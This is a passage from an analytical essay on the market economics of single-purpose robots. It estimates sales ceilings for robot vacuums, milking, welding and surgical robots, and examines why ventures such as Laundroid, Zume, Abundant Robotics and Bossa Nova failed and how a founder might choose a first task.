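EIA counted 132.5 million occupied homes in the United States in 2024. If 30% of them own a robot vacuum and each robot lasts five years, about 40 million homes own one and they buy about 8 million a year. The table gives yearly American sales, in millions, under other assumptions. Its last row uses the share of homes that own a washing machine.

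| Penetration | 3-year life | 5-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 13.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 26.5 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| 85% | 37.6 | 22.5 | 14.1 |

More durable robots are replaced less often, which lowers the limit on annual sales. Their maker therefore has to charge more for each one or earn money from it in another way. A maker that charges a subscription avoids this problem because its income depends on the number of robots in use.

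The same formula can estimate how many robot vacuums are in use from annual sales. If the world buys 24 million a year and each lasts five years, at most 120 million are in use. If sales grew by 18% a year to reach that level, the last five years' sales would total only about 89 million. Either figure is around 5% of the world's roughly two billion households. Many households are too poor to buy one or have unsuitable floors, so penetration among realistic buyers must be higher. Even so, Roborock said in July 2026 that penetration was still relatively low in many regions (Liao, 2026, *Roborock sees AI and niche features driving robot vacuum growth*).

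While a product is still spreading, sales to first-time buyers add to replacement sales, and total sales can rise well above the ceiling. Suppose that a machine with a twelve-year life goes from 10% to 50% of American homes in five years, as the microwave oven did. First-time buyers alone would buy 10.6 million a year. Once ownership levelled off at 50%, replacement sales would be about 5.5 million a year, and a company that had built factories for the boom would have twice the capacity it needed. If the same rise took 33 years, as the dishwasher's did, first-time buyers would add only 1.6 million a year, and sales would fall much less at the end. Investors tend to prefer the faster growth, but it is riskier for a manufacturer that mistakes boom sales for the permanent size of its market.

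Industrial robots show the same effect. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 4.66 million of them in use and assumes that each lasts twelve years. If that number stopped growing, sales would eventually settle near 390,000 a year, more than a quarter below the 542,000 that factories installed in 2024.

### Kiva's shelf-moving robots

Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, sold robots to the distribution centres of large retailers, with Staples and Walgreens among its early customers. In an ordinary warehouse, workers spend much of the day walking to shelves. Kiva's squat robots drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker, who stayed in one place and picked out the item. The robots needed no hands because people did the grasping, and they needed little perception because they followed barcode stickers on the floor in an area that people stayed out of.

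A customer had to put its stock on Kiva's shelves, lay out the floor for the robots and connect the system to its inventory software. A large installation cost millions of dollars. The system made sense only for warehouses that shipped a great many orders, so the number of such warehouses limited the market.

Amazon removed that limit by becoming Kiva's only customer. It bought the company in 2012 for $775 million and stopped selling the robots to other companies. Amazon had about 15,000 of them in its warehouses by the end of 2014, and in mid-2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, which implies average growth of almost 50% a year. The later total includes arms and other machines, although robots that carry shelves still do much of the work.

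Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, nine years after the company began. Kiva's investors did well, but most of the value of its invention has gone to Amazon. The $775 million purchase price, spread over a million robots, comes to $775 each. Other retailers lost a supplier, and new companies began to serve them. Quiet Logistics, which had been running its warehouses with Kiva robots, started Locus Robotics to build a replacement, and Locus now sells to other warehouses.

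An independent Kiva might have sold to many more companies, but each would have had to rebuild its warehouses. Amazon was building new warehouses anyway and could design them around the robots. Kiva's growth after Amazon bought it in 2012 is therefore weak evidence of how fast an independent supplier could have grown with the same product.

### Milking robots

Dutch dairy farmers began using commercial milking robots in 1992. A cow walks into a stall on its own to get feed. A tag on its collar identifies it, and an arm cleans the teats, finds them with a laser or camera and attaches the milking cups. The stall holds the cow roughly in place, and the system stores the position of each cow's teats from the last milking.

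A robotic milking stall serves about 60 cows and costs about $200,000. If it saves three hours of milking labor a day at $30 an hour and costs $8,000 a year to service, the farm saves $24,850 a year and recovers the purchase price in about eight years. Cows often give more milk when they can be milked more than twice a day. If the extra milk is worth $8,000 a year after feed costs, the payback period falls to about six years.

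Few restaurants would accept either figure, but farmers can, partly because the machines last longer than a decade and partly because the formula leaves out the value of escaping the milking schedule. Somebody has to milk the cows early every morning and every evening, including at Christmas, and a farming family may pay a good deal to avoid that.

Farms took roughly two decades to install tens of thousands of milking robots, mostly in northern Europe, where family farms are common and hired labour is expensive. The number of cows limits the market. The United States has about 9.4 million dairy cows, enough for 157,000 robotic stalls at 60 cows each. If each stall lasted twelve years, full adoption would mean about 13,000 sales a year. Actual adoption there is far lower because many American cows live in herds of thousands, which a few workers can milk cheaply in a large parlour.

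Lely, the Dutch company that introduced one of the first milking robots, is still among the leading makers, along with DeLaval of Sweden. Both have technicians near their customers, which probably helps protect them from cheaper competitors, because cows still need milking within hours when a robot breaks down.

### Car-welding robots

In 1961 the American company Unimation installed its first robot, the Unimate, at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it handled hot metal castings. The work was unpleasant, dangerous and repetitive. Around the end of the 1960s, General Motors put Unimates to work spot-welding car bodies at its factory in Lordstown, Ohio.

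Spot welding suited robots well. A car body needs thousands of welds at fixed positions, and the welding gun is heavy for a person to hold. A large car factory makes the same model for years, so it can spread the cost of integration over hundreds of thousands of cars. Few other industries had such long production runs, which is why the car industry dominated robot buying for decades.

Unimation, the first industrial robot company, sold itself to Westinghouse in 1983 and soon faded. The Japanese and European companies FANUC, Yaskawa, ABB and KUKA became the main suppliers, and integrators also took a large share of the money. Like Unimation, iRobot later lost its market.

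Carmakers remain important customers but no longer dominate. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that robots in the car industry accounted for about $3.2 billion of robot sales in 2024, or 7% of the total, and those in electronics for about $2.8 billion. Welding metal is still among the twenty most common jobs for robots.

### Surgical robots

Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci is a different kind of machine, because a surgeon controls its arms from a console throughout the operation and it replaces no one. Hospitals bought it to offer operations through small incisions with finer control than ordinary keyhole instruments allow. American regulators cleared it for general keyhole surgery in 2000, and prostate removal became its first big use.

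Judged by labour saved, the usual measure, the da Vinci would never pay for itself. A hospital earns the money back if the robot attracts patients and surgeons or shortens hospital stays, and some hospitals have surely bought one because a nearby hospital had.

Intuitive sells da Vinci surgical robots and the instruments they use, which must be replaced after a fixed number of uses. A robot that costs $1.8 million and does 300 operations a year for ten years, using $1,800 of instruments in each, would bring in $5.4 million from instruments, three times its own price. In 2024 Intuitive had revenue of about $8.4 billion, roughly 84% of it from instruments, service, leases and other recurring sources. About 9,900 da Vinci robots were then in use worldwide.

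This market is limited by the number of hospitals with enough suitable operations, the time surgeons need for training, and the approvals each new use requires. These obstacles also keep out competitors, who have to get their own approvals and persuade surgeons to retrain. Intuitive merged with its main early competitor, Computer Motion, in 2003.

### Many cheap robots, few expensive ones

Cai and colleagues compared the number of robots sold with their value. They used 2024 unit counts from the International Federation of Robotics, covering 20.8 million robots, and market value estimates from the data company Statista. The table groups their figures into four kinds of robot. The value per robot is the market value divided by the number sold.

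| Kind of robot | Units, 2024 | Share of units | Estimated value | Share of value | Value per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 20.1 million | 97% | $15.8 billion | 34% | $790 |
| Industrial | 542,000 | 2.6% | $9.2 billion | 20% | $17,000 |
| Professional service | 199,000 | 1.0% | $7.8 billion | 17% | $39,000 |
| Medical | 17,000 | 0.1% | $13.2 billion | 29% | $790,000 |

Floor cleaners made up 76.7% of all units. An average medical robot was worth about as much as a thousand consumer robots, so 17,000 medical robots brought in nearly as much money as 20 million consumer robots.

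The values are much less certain than the pattern. Cai and colleagues estimated a price range for each type of robot, then scaled the prices to match Statista's totals. For surgical robots, they started with a range of $600,000 to $2.5 million and arrived at an average of $1.8 million, which puts the 6,612 robots sold at $11.9 billion. At $600,000 each, they would be worth about $4 billion. Intuitive placed only about 1,500 da Vinci robots in hospitals that year, and many of the others were probably cheaper, so $11.9 billion is likely too high for the machines alone. Spending on instruments and service would add to the total for surgical robots.

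The counts also have gaps. They include about 16 million floor cleaners, while IDC's figures imply around 20 million robot vacuums in 2024. The $17,000 figure for an industrial robot is roughly the price of the arm alone, excluding integration.

Cai and colleagues also found that the mix of robots changed little between 2015 and 2024. The largest shift was in the category that includes cleaning, which grew from about 66% of units to 76%. Some of this stability comes from the Federation's categories, which change slowly. But the stability also suggests that large new markets for robots are rare, and that most growth over the decade came from jobs robots were already doing.

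### Which pioneers kept their markets

Intuitive and Lely still lead the markets they opened, while iRobot and Unimation lost theirs and Kiva's owners sold early. Any explanation drawn from five cases is a guess, but one possible reason is that Intuitive and Lely have a continuing relationship with each customer, who needs instruments, approvals or a technician on call. Someone replacing a worn-out Roomba had little to lose by switching brands.

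On that reading, the dishwashing and laundry robots of 2026 look more like milking robots than the Roomba, since their makers install them, inspect them and charge monthly. But a restaurant can end a subscription more easily than a farmer can replace a $200,000 stall, so the protection may be weaker.

### How markets passed their first ceiling

Several of these markets looked small at first but outgrew the estimate. In terms of the formula, companies found more possible buyers, raised penetration or shortened the time between purchases.

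More people buy a machine as its cost falls. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that between 1949 and 1983 the working time needed to buy a refrigerator, adjusted for quality, fell by 8.1% a year. At that rate, it would end the period at about 6% of its starting value. No American household had a refrigerator in 1925, and practically all of them did by 1978. A robot's price also determines which businesses could consider buying it. The laundry in the payback section, which has two worker-hours of folding a day, can't justify a $60,000 arm but might buy one at $15,000 if the running costs also fell.

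New features attract people who rejected earlier models and lead existing owners to replace machines that still work. In the American example above, cutting the time between purchases from five years to three would raise yearly sales from 8 million to 13.3 million with no new owners. IDC credits the leading Chinese makers with visible upgrades, sometimes several in a year, such as lidar and docks that empty the robot's bin. This strategy depends on having useful features to add. A ten-year-old dishwasher cleans about as well as a new one, so few people replace it early.

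The market for an appliance can grow as it reaches new countries. Shipments of robot vacuums grew by 95.6% in the Middle East and Africa in 2025 and by 40.3% in central and eastern Europe, according to IDC. Older appliances also spread from country to country, but slowly. In 2005, 82% of American households had a washing machine, compared with 64% in Mexico and 36% in Brazil. Saved time is worth less in poorer countries because wages are lower, and a family that already employs a cleaner has less use for such machines.

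A company or technology can gain a second market by moving into similar jobs. The da Vinci surgical robot spread from prostate operations to hysterectomies and hernia repairs, often in hospitals that already owned one. Makers of robot vacuums now also sell robots that wash windows, clean pools and mow lawns. Sales of window-cleaning robots rose 70.4% in 2025, although IDC finds that the cheaper ones are hard to tell apart and compete on price.

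Restricting where a robot can work can greatly reduce its sales, as it did with lawn mowers. Older robotic mowers need a wire around the edge of the lawn, which the owner or an installer has to lay. The wire made the mowers easier to build, but it kept many gardeners from buying one. Newer mowers find the edge with satellite positioning, cameras or lidar. In 2025 shipments of mowers without a wire grew by 182.4% to 1.32 million, about two-thirds of the market, while shipments of mowers with one fell by 10.1%.

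## Why have so many single-purpose robots failed?

Companies have built single-purpose robots that never went on sale, or that customers tried and then gave up. When such a company closes, its managers usually say that it ran out of money. That is true of almost every company that closes, so a more useful question is why investors or customers stopped paying.

### Two machines for folding laundry at home

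Laundroid was a cabinet designed to fold clean clothes and sort them by family member. Seven Dreamers Laboratories, a Tokyo start-up, showed a prototype in 2015 and raised more than ¥10 billion (about $89 million), The Japan Times (2019) reports. Engadget (2019) reports that the company originally promised a single machine that would wash, dry, iron and fold. It cut the plan to folding and sorting, postponed the launch twice, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 with ¥2.2 billion of debt and no product on sale.

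A spokesman for the bankrupt Japanese maker of a laundry-folding machine said that the company could not raise enough money for development and had found it difficult to make the robot good enough. The robot's shortcomings probably explain why the company could not raise the money. The machine could take up to ten minutes to fold a shirt, according to Geekspin's *Japanese folding laundry machine maker has gone bankrupt* (2019). According to Gizmodo, it had trouble with even basic garments, and users had to prepare the clothes before putting them in.

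Laundroid's slowness need not have mattered. The Roomba was slow too, and a household could have left 30 garments in the cabinet overnight. The price was a bigger obstacle. *Consumer robots still struggle as Laundroid maker Seven Dreamers files for bankruptcy* (Demaitre, 2019) puts it at about $16,500. If an hour of folding a week is worth $780 a year, as in the earlier household example, Laundroid would have taken 21 years to pay for itself, even if it had done all the folding.

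FoldiMate, a Californian company, kept its machine cheap by leaving the hardest part to the owner, who clipped each garment to the front. The machine then pulled it in and folded it. In effect it was a small version of an industrial laundry's folding machine, fed by the owner. When a reporter from The Verge (2019) tried a prototype at the CES trade show, it folded a T-shirt neatly in about five seconds. It could not take baby clothes or large bed linen. The company aimed to start selling the machine by the end of 2019 for under $1,000.

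FoldiMate's laundry-folding machine would have saved its owner very little time. If a person folds a garment by hand in 15 seconds, a load of 30 takes seven and a half minutes. FoldiMate estimated about five minutes for a load, and the owner would have had to stand there feeding the machine throughout. At four loads a week and $15 an hour, the time saved is worth about $130 a year, so a $1,000 machine would take nearly eight years to pay for itself. Some people might still have bought one to get neater shirts.

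FoldiMate closed in 2021, according to its Wikipedia article. The Verge had reported that the company was entering the costly manufacturing stage. That expense may be why it closed.

### Zume's pizza robots

Alex Garden and Julia Collins founded Zume in 2015 to make pizza with robots and bake it in trucks on the way to the customer. According to Fortune (2023), the company raised about $445 million, including $375 million from the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2018.

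Zume's robots pressed dough, spread sauce and lifted pizzas in and out of ovens, but people still had to load the racks of unbaked pizzas into the trucks. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the cheese tended to run everywhere when a truck turned or hit a bump. Zume stopped baking on the move, parked the trucks in central places and sent the pizzas out by car and moped. A former employee quoted in Business Insider's *How a video game wunderkind promised a robot revolution that mesmerized SoftBank* said that the robots could not pass food safety inspections because they shed metal shavings. Business Insider saw photographs of shavings in the food preparation area.

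Zume also had very little work for its machines. In 2018 a spokesperson told Business Insider that the kitchen could make about 370 pizzas an hour. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the company's revenue in 2019 was well under $1 million. Even if all of it had come from $15 pizzas, Zume would have sold fewer than 67,000, which its kitchen could have made in about 180 hours. In mid-2018 its managers projected revenue of about $250 million for the last quarter of 2020, mostly from services to other food companies.

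Zume is an awkward case because it sold pizzas instead of robots. Customers don't care who makes their pizza, so the robots could help only by making it cheaper or better. McKenzie, in *Robot-cooked pizza delivered to your door*, notes that Zume charged a premium price for pizza that customers found only okay. He argues that the company had recreated the automation of a frozen-pizza factory, at great cost and on a much smaller scale. Ordinary kitchens and mopeds were already used to make and deliver pizza.

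In December 2019 SoftBank decided against further funding, and a month later Zume stopped making pizza and cut about 360 jobs. It then tried to sell compostable food packaging, and closed in 2023.

### Abundant Robotics' apple picker

Abundant Robotics, which began as part of the research institute SRI International, built a machine that found ripe apples with cameras and sucked them off the tree through a vacuum tube. The company raised $20 million in grants and venture capital. In December 2021, five months after it closed, co-founder Curt Salisbury told Washington State fruit growers that it had run out of money, Good Fruit Grower reports.

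Salisbury said the investors wanted Abundant to charge growers $20 for each bin of apples and spend only $10 on picking it, and that the prototype took 66 minutes to fill a bin, against a goal of 50. At that speed it would have earned about $18 an hour, with about $9 of that to cover the machine, transport, repairs and anyone looking after it.

The short harvest season made the problem worse. *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business* (Crowe, 2021) describes a plan to work two 90-day harvests a year, one in each hemisphere. If the machine had picked nonstop for all 180 days, it would have filled about 3,900 bins and earned $79,000. The company could spend at most half of that, about $39,000. A machine that cost $300,000 and lasted five years would have cost $60,000 a year, not counting repairs or shipping across the equator. If the machine had met the goal of 50 minutes per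 bin, the budget would have been about $52,000, still too little.

Salisbury thought the company needed about $2 million more in revenue to keep its investors. At $20 a bin, that is 100,000 bins, or about 25 years of work for one machine running day and night in both harvests. Abundant had one machine, and Good Fruit Grower reports that it was also not reliable enough in the field.

Abundant might have been able to charge more. Avi Kahani, who ran a rival harvester company, said growers were paying a lot more than $20 a bin for picking, though as a competitor he had reason to describe the market as a good one. Abundant's investors wanted a low price so that growers would adopt the machine quickly, which left the company with less money to pay for an expensive machine.

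According to Crowe, Abundant's liquidation memo attributes the company's failure to weak market traction during the pandemic, which differs from Salisbury's explanation. The memo advertised Abundant's patents and equipment to possible buyers, so its author had a strong reason not to blame the machine. Salisbury's account is more credible because he was working for Amazon by the time he spoke and had less to gain from any particular explanation.

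### Bossa Nova's shelf scanner

Bossa Nova Robotics built a robot that rolled down supermarket aisles and checked whether products were in stock and had the right price tags. In 2018 Walmart was testing it in 50 stores to see whether it could do these checks more cheaply than workers, according to Fortune (2018). AI Business' *Walmart bins Bossa Nova shelf-scanning robots, enters Cruise autonomous delivery partnership* reports that Walmart said in January 2020 it would put the robots in 1,000 of its 4,700 American stores. By November the robots were in about 500 stores, and Walmart had ended the contract.

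*Walmart Unplugs Its Fleet of Shelf-Scanning Robots* (Das, 2020) summarizes the reasons the Wall Street Journal reported for Walmart's decision. Walmart had found other, often simpler methods that worked just as well. More customers were ordering online, so more employees were walking the aisles to collect orders and could spot empty shelves as they went. The head of Walmart's American business was also worried about how shoppers would react to the robots.

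A robot can also lose value without getting any worse, if workers start doing its job in the course of other work. Suppose checking a store's shelves for gaps takes a worker two hours a day at $30 an hour. A robot that does the checking but leaves the refilling to workers is worth about $22,000 a year to the store. If workers collecting orders already notice three-quarters of the gaps, the robot is worth only about $5,500.

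Bossa Nova's founder, Sarjoun Skaff, said in Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish* that the hardware had "excelled" in more than 500 stores, but he did not comment directly on Walmart's decision. He and Walmart may both be right, since a robot can work well and still not be worth paying for. *Walmart Ends Contract with Bossa Nova Robotics* reports that about half of Bossa Nova's staff lost their jobs. Kiva also came to depend on one large retailer, but Amazon bought the company and Kiva's investors did well.

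### Sorting the causes

The table marks the causes that seem to have mattered most in each case as "main" and those that contributed as "part". These are judgements based on incomplete accounts, especially for FoldiMate.

| Cause | Laundroid | FoldiMate | Zume | Abundant | Bossa Nova |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still had to do part of the job | part | main | part | part | part |
| The robot was slower or dearer than the alternative | main | part | part | main | |
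| A simpler method did as well | | | main | | main |
| Too little work, because of a short season or few orders | | | part | part | |
| One large customer left | | | | | main |
| Costs ran ahead of funding | main | part | main | main | |

Only Bossa Nova had put robots into hundreds of customers' sites. The other companies got into trouble with machines that were unfinished, unreliable or too expensive, so they never found out how many people would have bought a good one.

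Laundroid and Abundant's apple picker had narrow tasks but had to handle a lot of variety. A family's laundry contains every kind of garment, and apple trees vary in shape. Salisbury said that picking from a canopy 20 inches deep cost twice as much as picking from one 10 inches deep, so the same robot might have been much closer to paying for itself in an orchard of thin, flat trees. The laundry robots that businesses now use mostly avoid this variety by folding towels and napkins.

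The causes also make each other worse. A machine that fills bins slowly earns less per hour, and a short season gives it fewer hours, so Abundant could only have afforded a very cheap machine. With a faster picker or a longer season, it might have been able to afford the same hardware.

### Jones's list of defunct robot companies

In his 2020 essay, Jones, the Roomba's co-inventor, lists eleven robot ventures that had closed since the Roomba's launch. Most of these companies were not selling single-purpose robots, so the list is weaker evidence against such robots than it first appears.

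Anki and Reach Robotics made toys and games. Jibo, Kuri and Keecker were home robots for companionship or entertainment. Demaitre writes that their makers failed to show how they were more useful than a smart speaker. Hease Robotics made a robot that greeted visitors. Unbounded Robotics sold a mobile robot with one arm, largely for research. Rethink Robotics sold factory robots that could do many jobs. Its chief executive said it ran low on cash when sales fell short, according to MIT Technology Review's *The demise of Rethink Robotics* (2018).

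The remaining three are Aria Insights, which made surveillance drones; Blue Workforce, which made factory robots for picking and packing; and Laundroid, the only one of the eleven that was meant to do one household chore.

Jones draws a similar conclusion. He used to ask the designers of cute robots what their robots did, and when they answered "Everything!", he took that to mean the robots did nothing. An owner soon sees all of a companion robot's tricks and stops switching it on. His three successful examples (the Roomba, Kiva's robots and Husqvarna's lawn mower) each do one job, although the Roomba's maker, iRobot, went bankrupt five years after he wrote. Jones chose both lists to make his point, and he was selling a single-purpose weeding robot at the time.

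### Flippy, which has stayed small

Miso Robotics has sold Flippy, its robot for restaurant fry stations, for years, and has stayed in business but grown little. At the end of 2025, 14 were in use, at the burger chain White Castle and at Insert Coin, according to Miso Robotics' *Form 1-A POS* (2026), a document for prospective investors. Two years earlier there were 17, Rogelberg reports. A June 2025 press release on Business Wire (2025) gave the number as 20 and promised new installations every week through September.

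Some customers have stopped using Flippy. CaliBurger removed its last one in December 2024, and Jack in the Box removed its only one in November 2025. In 2023 White Castle said it wanted a Flippy in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, or more than 100.

Rich Hull, Miso's chief executive, blames weak sales in 2024 on the work of developing the robot's third generation, and argues that the third generation of a new technology is usually the one that spreads. Miso says the new robot is half the size of the previous one and twice as fast. Hull also told Rogelberg that the arm cost $80,000 to produce five years ago and now costs 80% less. Miso has shown some signs of progress in 2026. Flippy had fried 5 million baskets by March, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026). In June Miso bought Zume's technology and more than 300 patents,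 partly to move into pizza, Food On Demand reports.

A restaurant pays about $5,000 a month for Flippy, or $60,000 a year. If labor costs $30 an hour, Flippy has to save about five and a half hours of work a day, every day of the year, to cover its fee. Miso says it can also save on oil and wasted food and help a restaurant sell more, for a total benefit of over $100,000 a year. A busy restaurant might recover the fee, but one with a short evening rush probably would not.

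Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026) reports revenue of $514,798 for 2025, up 34% from 2024, and a net loss of $19.5 million. Providing the robots and services cost $1.43 million, almost three times the revenue. In 2024 Miso spent $4.1 million on sales and marketing, more than ten times its revenue that year, and it attributes the increase over 2023 to promoting its share offerings. Its accumulated losses had reached $142.8 million by June 2025, and the company warns in its filing of substantial doubt about whether it can stay in business.

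A company can stay small without failing if its costs are small too. Suppose each Flippy brings in $60,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to supply and support, leaving $35,000. If Miso's 45 employees cost $150,000 each a year, about 190 robots would cover them, and a company of that size could keep operating indefinitely. To cover its 2025 level of spending, Miso would need about 530. White Castle's plan alone would have provided more than half of the 190.

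Lely and the other makers of milking robots have done well in a market limited by the number of cows. Miso earns too little from its few robots to pay even a modest staff, but it spends as if it will soon have far more of them and tells investors that frying is a $4 billion opportunity. It can survive without winning over many restaurants as long as people keep buying its shares. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a fry station robot is profitable for its maker, and its closure would be weak evidence that no such robot could be.

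### How often do such companies fail?

Nobody seems to have made a reliable count of failed single-purpose robots. Reporters write about companies that raised a lot of money or impressed people at trade shows, so a small company that closed after two trials may leave no trace. Even trials by well-known companies can end quietly. Miso reported the removal of Jack in the Box's only robot in a filing that it had to make because it sells shares to the public, and a private company would not have had to tell anyone.

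Any failure rate calculated from published examples depends on who chose them. Jones's essay names eleven failures and three successes, which gives a rate of 79%, but most of the failures on his list were not single-purpose robots.

The closest thing to a base rate is for start-ups in general. McKenzie writes that almost 90% of British start-ups survive their first year but fewer than half last more than five. Seven Dreamers and Abundant each lasted about five years, Zume eight and FoldiMate nine, so none of them closed unusually early. The comparison makes them look better than it should, because companies that close in their first year rarely become famous enough for anyone to study. These four also had far more money than an ordinary start-up, so they could keep going for years without a profitable product.

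A reliable count of failures would take every company that raised money for a single-purpose robot in a given year and follow it for ten years, even if it changed products or was sold. It would also have to record whether the robots stayed in use, because neither a company's survival nor a robot's sale shows that they did. Bossa Nova stayed in business after its largest contract ended, and Advanced.Farm, which makes a strawberry harvester, bought Abundant's harvester to learn from it, with no plans to revive it.

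## How should a company choose its first task and customer?

Some of the problems that closed these companies were visible before anyone built a robot. Abundant, for example, could have looked up the length of an apple harvest. The best-known rules for checking a task in advance come from Joe Jones.

### Jones's three rules

In *Robots at the tipping point*, Jones (2006) credited the Roomba's success to doing a task that customers care about, at a competitive price, without breakthrough technology. He turned these points into three rules in a 2020 essay.

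Jones's first rule is to do a valuable task. A mown lawn is worth having every week, while the charm of a cute robot wears off. But some customers buy robots that do no useful chore. Anvil Robotics sells robot arms and developer kits to hundreds of teams. Its chief executive, Mike Xia, told Asplund in *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* that the biggest source of repeat purchases is companies that collect training data, some of which have spent $50,000 to $80,000. These companies have the arms pick up and put down objects only to record them doing it. Jones's rule still holds if making recordings counts as a task, but a founder working through a list of chores would have missed these buyers.

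The second rule is to use technology that already exists. Jones warns that depending on a research project can delay a product indefinitely, and Laundroid's two postponed launches fit that pattern. Armstrong broke this rule and still reached the market after long research on perception, though that research was limited to one class of objects. The tasks that existing technology can do also change over time. Folding a towel was a research problem in 2015, and a few laundries now pay robot makers to do it.

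The third rule is to do the task for less than existing solutions, because customers want the result and won't pay extra to have a robot produce it. The exception is a buyer who cannot find workers. According to the National Restaurant Association's *Research Insight* (2026), being one person short can cost a restaurant hundreds of dollars a shift. If a dishwasher costs $184 for an eight-hour shift and a robot rents for $250 a day, the robot is a bad buy for a restaurant that can hire someone, but it is worth renting if the restaurant would otherwise be short-staffed and lose $300 in business.

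But labor shortages can end before a product is ready. The association found that 78% of restaurant operators lacked enough staff to meet demand in 2021, but only 22% did in 2025. A founder who set a price during the shortage and then spent four years on development would have lost most of the customers willing to pay it.

### Criteria a founder can measure

Two tasks can both pass Jones's rules and still differ greatly as businesses. Nine measurements help to separate them.

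The value of the work depends on the hours that the task takes at one site each day, the wage and turnover of the people who do it, and the share of the whole job that the robot covers. Turnover matters because a new hourly employee takes 31.8 days on average to contribute more than they cost, according to the National Restaurant Association. Restaurants replace dishwashers at a rate of 124% a year, so they go through about 39 such days a year for each dishwashing job. The share of the job that the robot covers matters because a restaurant that still has to keep someone at the sink all evening saves nothing.

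Two more considerations concern difficulty: how much the objects vary and how serious one failure is. To measure variation in the objects, a founder can count the kinds that make up 95% of a site's volume. *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026), co-written by Evan Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, lists other kinds of variation: the workplace, the number of steps, the people nearby, how clear the instructions are and what the robot must do when something goes wrong. A failure can waste a few seconds, as with a badly folded towel, or ruin a meal.

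The other four determine how many robots the company can sell:

- the number of near-identical sites, where the same machine works without redesign
- who signs the purchase
- which safety approvals the robot needs
- whether the site has room for it

Ideally, the person who signs the contract is the one whose budget pays the wages. A plant manager can decide from a payback figure, but a worker who wants the robot may have no budget for it. A chain's head office can order hundreds of robots at once, but it can also cancel them all, as Walmart did with Bossa Nova's.

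Adding up scores on these measurements would be a mistake, because one bad result can make good results on the others irrelevant. For example, a robot that does well on every other measurement is useless in a kitchen with no room for it.

### Moore's first market

None of these measurements shows whether one sale makes the next one easier, which is the main subject of Geoffrey Moore's *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), a book on selling new technology. The "chasm" is the gap between early adopters, who buy because they believe in a vision, and mainstream customers, who want a compelling reason to buy and proof that the product works.

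Moore's advice follows from his definition of a market, in which customers must share a need and "reference each other when making a buying decision" (quoted in Taussig, 2011, *Why Geoffrey Moore believed in monolithic markets*). If a company sells the same heart monitor to a doctor in Boston and another in Zaire, Moore counts two markets, because neither doctor is likely to hear from the other. No company can afford to pay for every contact with a customer, so it needs customers who tell each other about its product.

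Geoffrey Moore tells companies to dominate one or two narrow segments before going further, in a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Strategy for Breaching the Chasm*. The right segment is big enough to matter, small enough to lead and a good match for what the company does best, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Geoffrey Moore on finding your beachhead, crossing the chasm*. For a robot maker, twenty machines in one region's laundries are worth more than twenty spread across twenty industries, because laundry managers in the region will know someone who has one and a single technician can look after them all.

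This seems to conflict with Jones, who lists a large market among the conditions for a successful robot. The two are compatible if the first market is small and leads to others. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture recommends starting with the easiest market that is big enough to make the company cash-flow positive and positions it to win others.

Jones recalls in TechRepublic's *Joe Jones* that iRobot had no obvious next task after floors, because cleaning windows or toilets takes entirely different technology. He left in 2006 to found Harvest Automation, which made greenhouse robots, because he thought one farming robot would lead naturally to another. Harvest shipped robots to 30 farms, but the market developed slowly and the company branched out into warehouses. Makers of robot vacuums did eventually sell window-cleaning robots, which used different technology but sold to the same households.

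Taussig, a venture capitalist, is sceptical of plans that count on adjacent markets. Founders often tell him that their first market is small but the adjacent ones add up to over $1 billion. He objects that if each market needs a new way of reaching customers, the company has to pay for market development again, and that some companies fail this way. A founder who names a second market should therefore say which of the engineering, selling and support costs would not have to be repeated there. Harvest's plan relied only on reusing its engineering.

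### Three candidates compared

Suppose an American company can build one robot and is choosing between folding towels in industrial laundries, loading dishwashers in restaurants and folding clothes at home. The table compares the three tasks on the nine criteria, with estimates marked "est."

| Criterion | Towels, industrial laundry | Dishes, restaurant | Clothes, home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of the task per site | 33 a day, six days a week (est.) | 7 a day (est.) | 10 minutes a day (est.) |
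| Sites | About 2,300 | 237,000 (est.), with different kitchens | 132.5 million, all different |
| Variation in objects | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost of one failure | A refold, unless the robot stops | A broken plate, or no clean plates at dinner | A refold |
| Share of the job covered | Most of the folding, none of the sorting or carting | 70% (est.), leaving pots and scraping | 85% of the folding (est.), no putting away |
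| Wage and turnover | $16.75 an hour; keeping staff is somewhat difficult | $16.73 an hour; 124% a year | Unpaid |
| Who signs | Plant manager or head office | Owner or a chain's head office | Householder |
| Safety approval | A fence can keep trained staff away | Staff within reach; food hygiene rules | Children and pets within reach |
| Room | Usually (est.) | Scarce (est.) | Scarce (est.) |

Mewayz's *Linen and Uniform Supply* counts 2,327 American laundry sites with 113,611 employees, or about 49 per site. First Research's *Linen & Uniform Supply Services Industry Profile* puts the number of sites at about 2,400. If five of the 49 employees fold towels or feed a folding machine, the task takes 200 worker-hours a week. The median wage for laundry and dry-cleaning workers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal and Laundry Services* and covers 97,260 people, many of them at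 dry cleaners and small shops. In an American Laundry News survey, 69% of laundries called keeping staff "somewhat difficult" and only 8% "very difficult".

The National Restaurant Association counts 473,968 restaurant dishwashing jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives nearly the same number, with a median wage of $16.73 an hour. If each site employed two dishwashers, there would be about 237,000 sites. If each dishwasher worked 25 hours a week, each site would use 50 worker-hours a week.

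The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population* reports that Americans aged 15 and over spend an average of 0.17 hours a day on all laundry tasks. If a home has two such people and half of that time goes to folding, the household folds for about 1.2 hours a week, close to the one hour assumed in earlier examples.

### How many hours each robot needs

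Rearranging the payback formula gives the hours of work that a robot has to replace to be worth its price:

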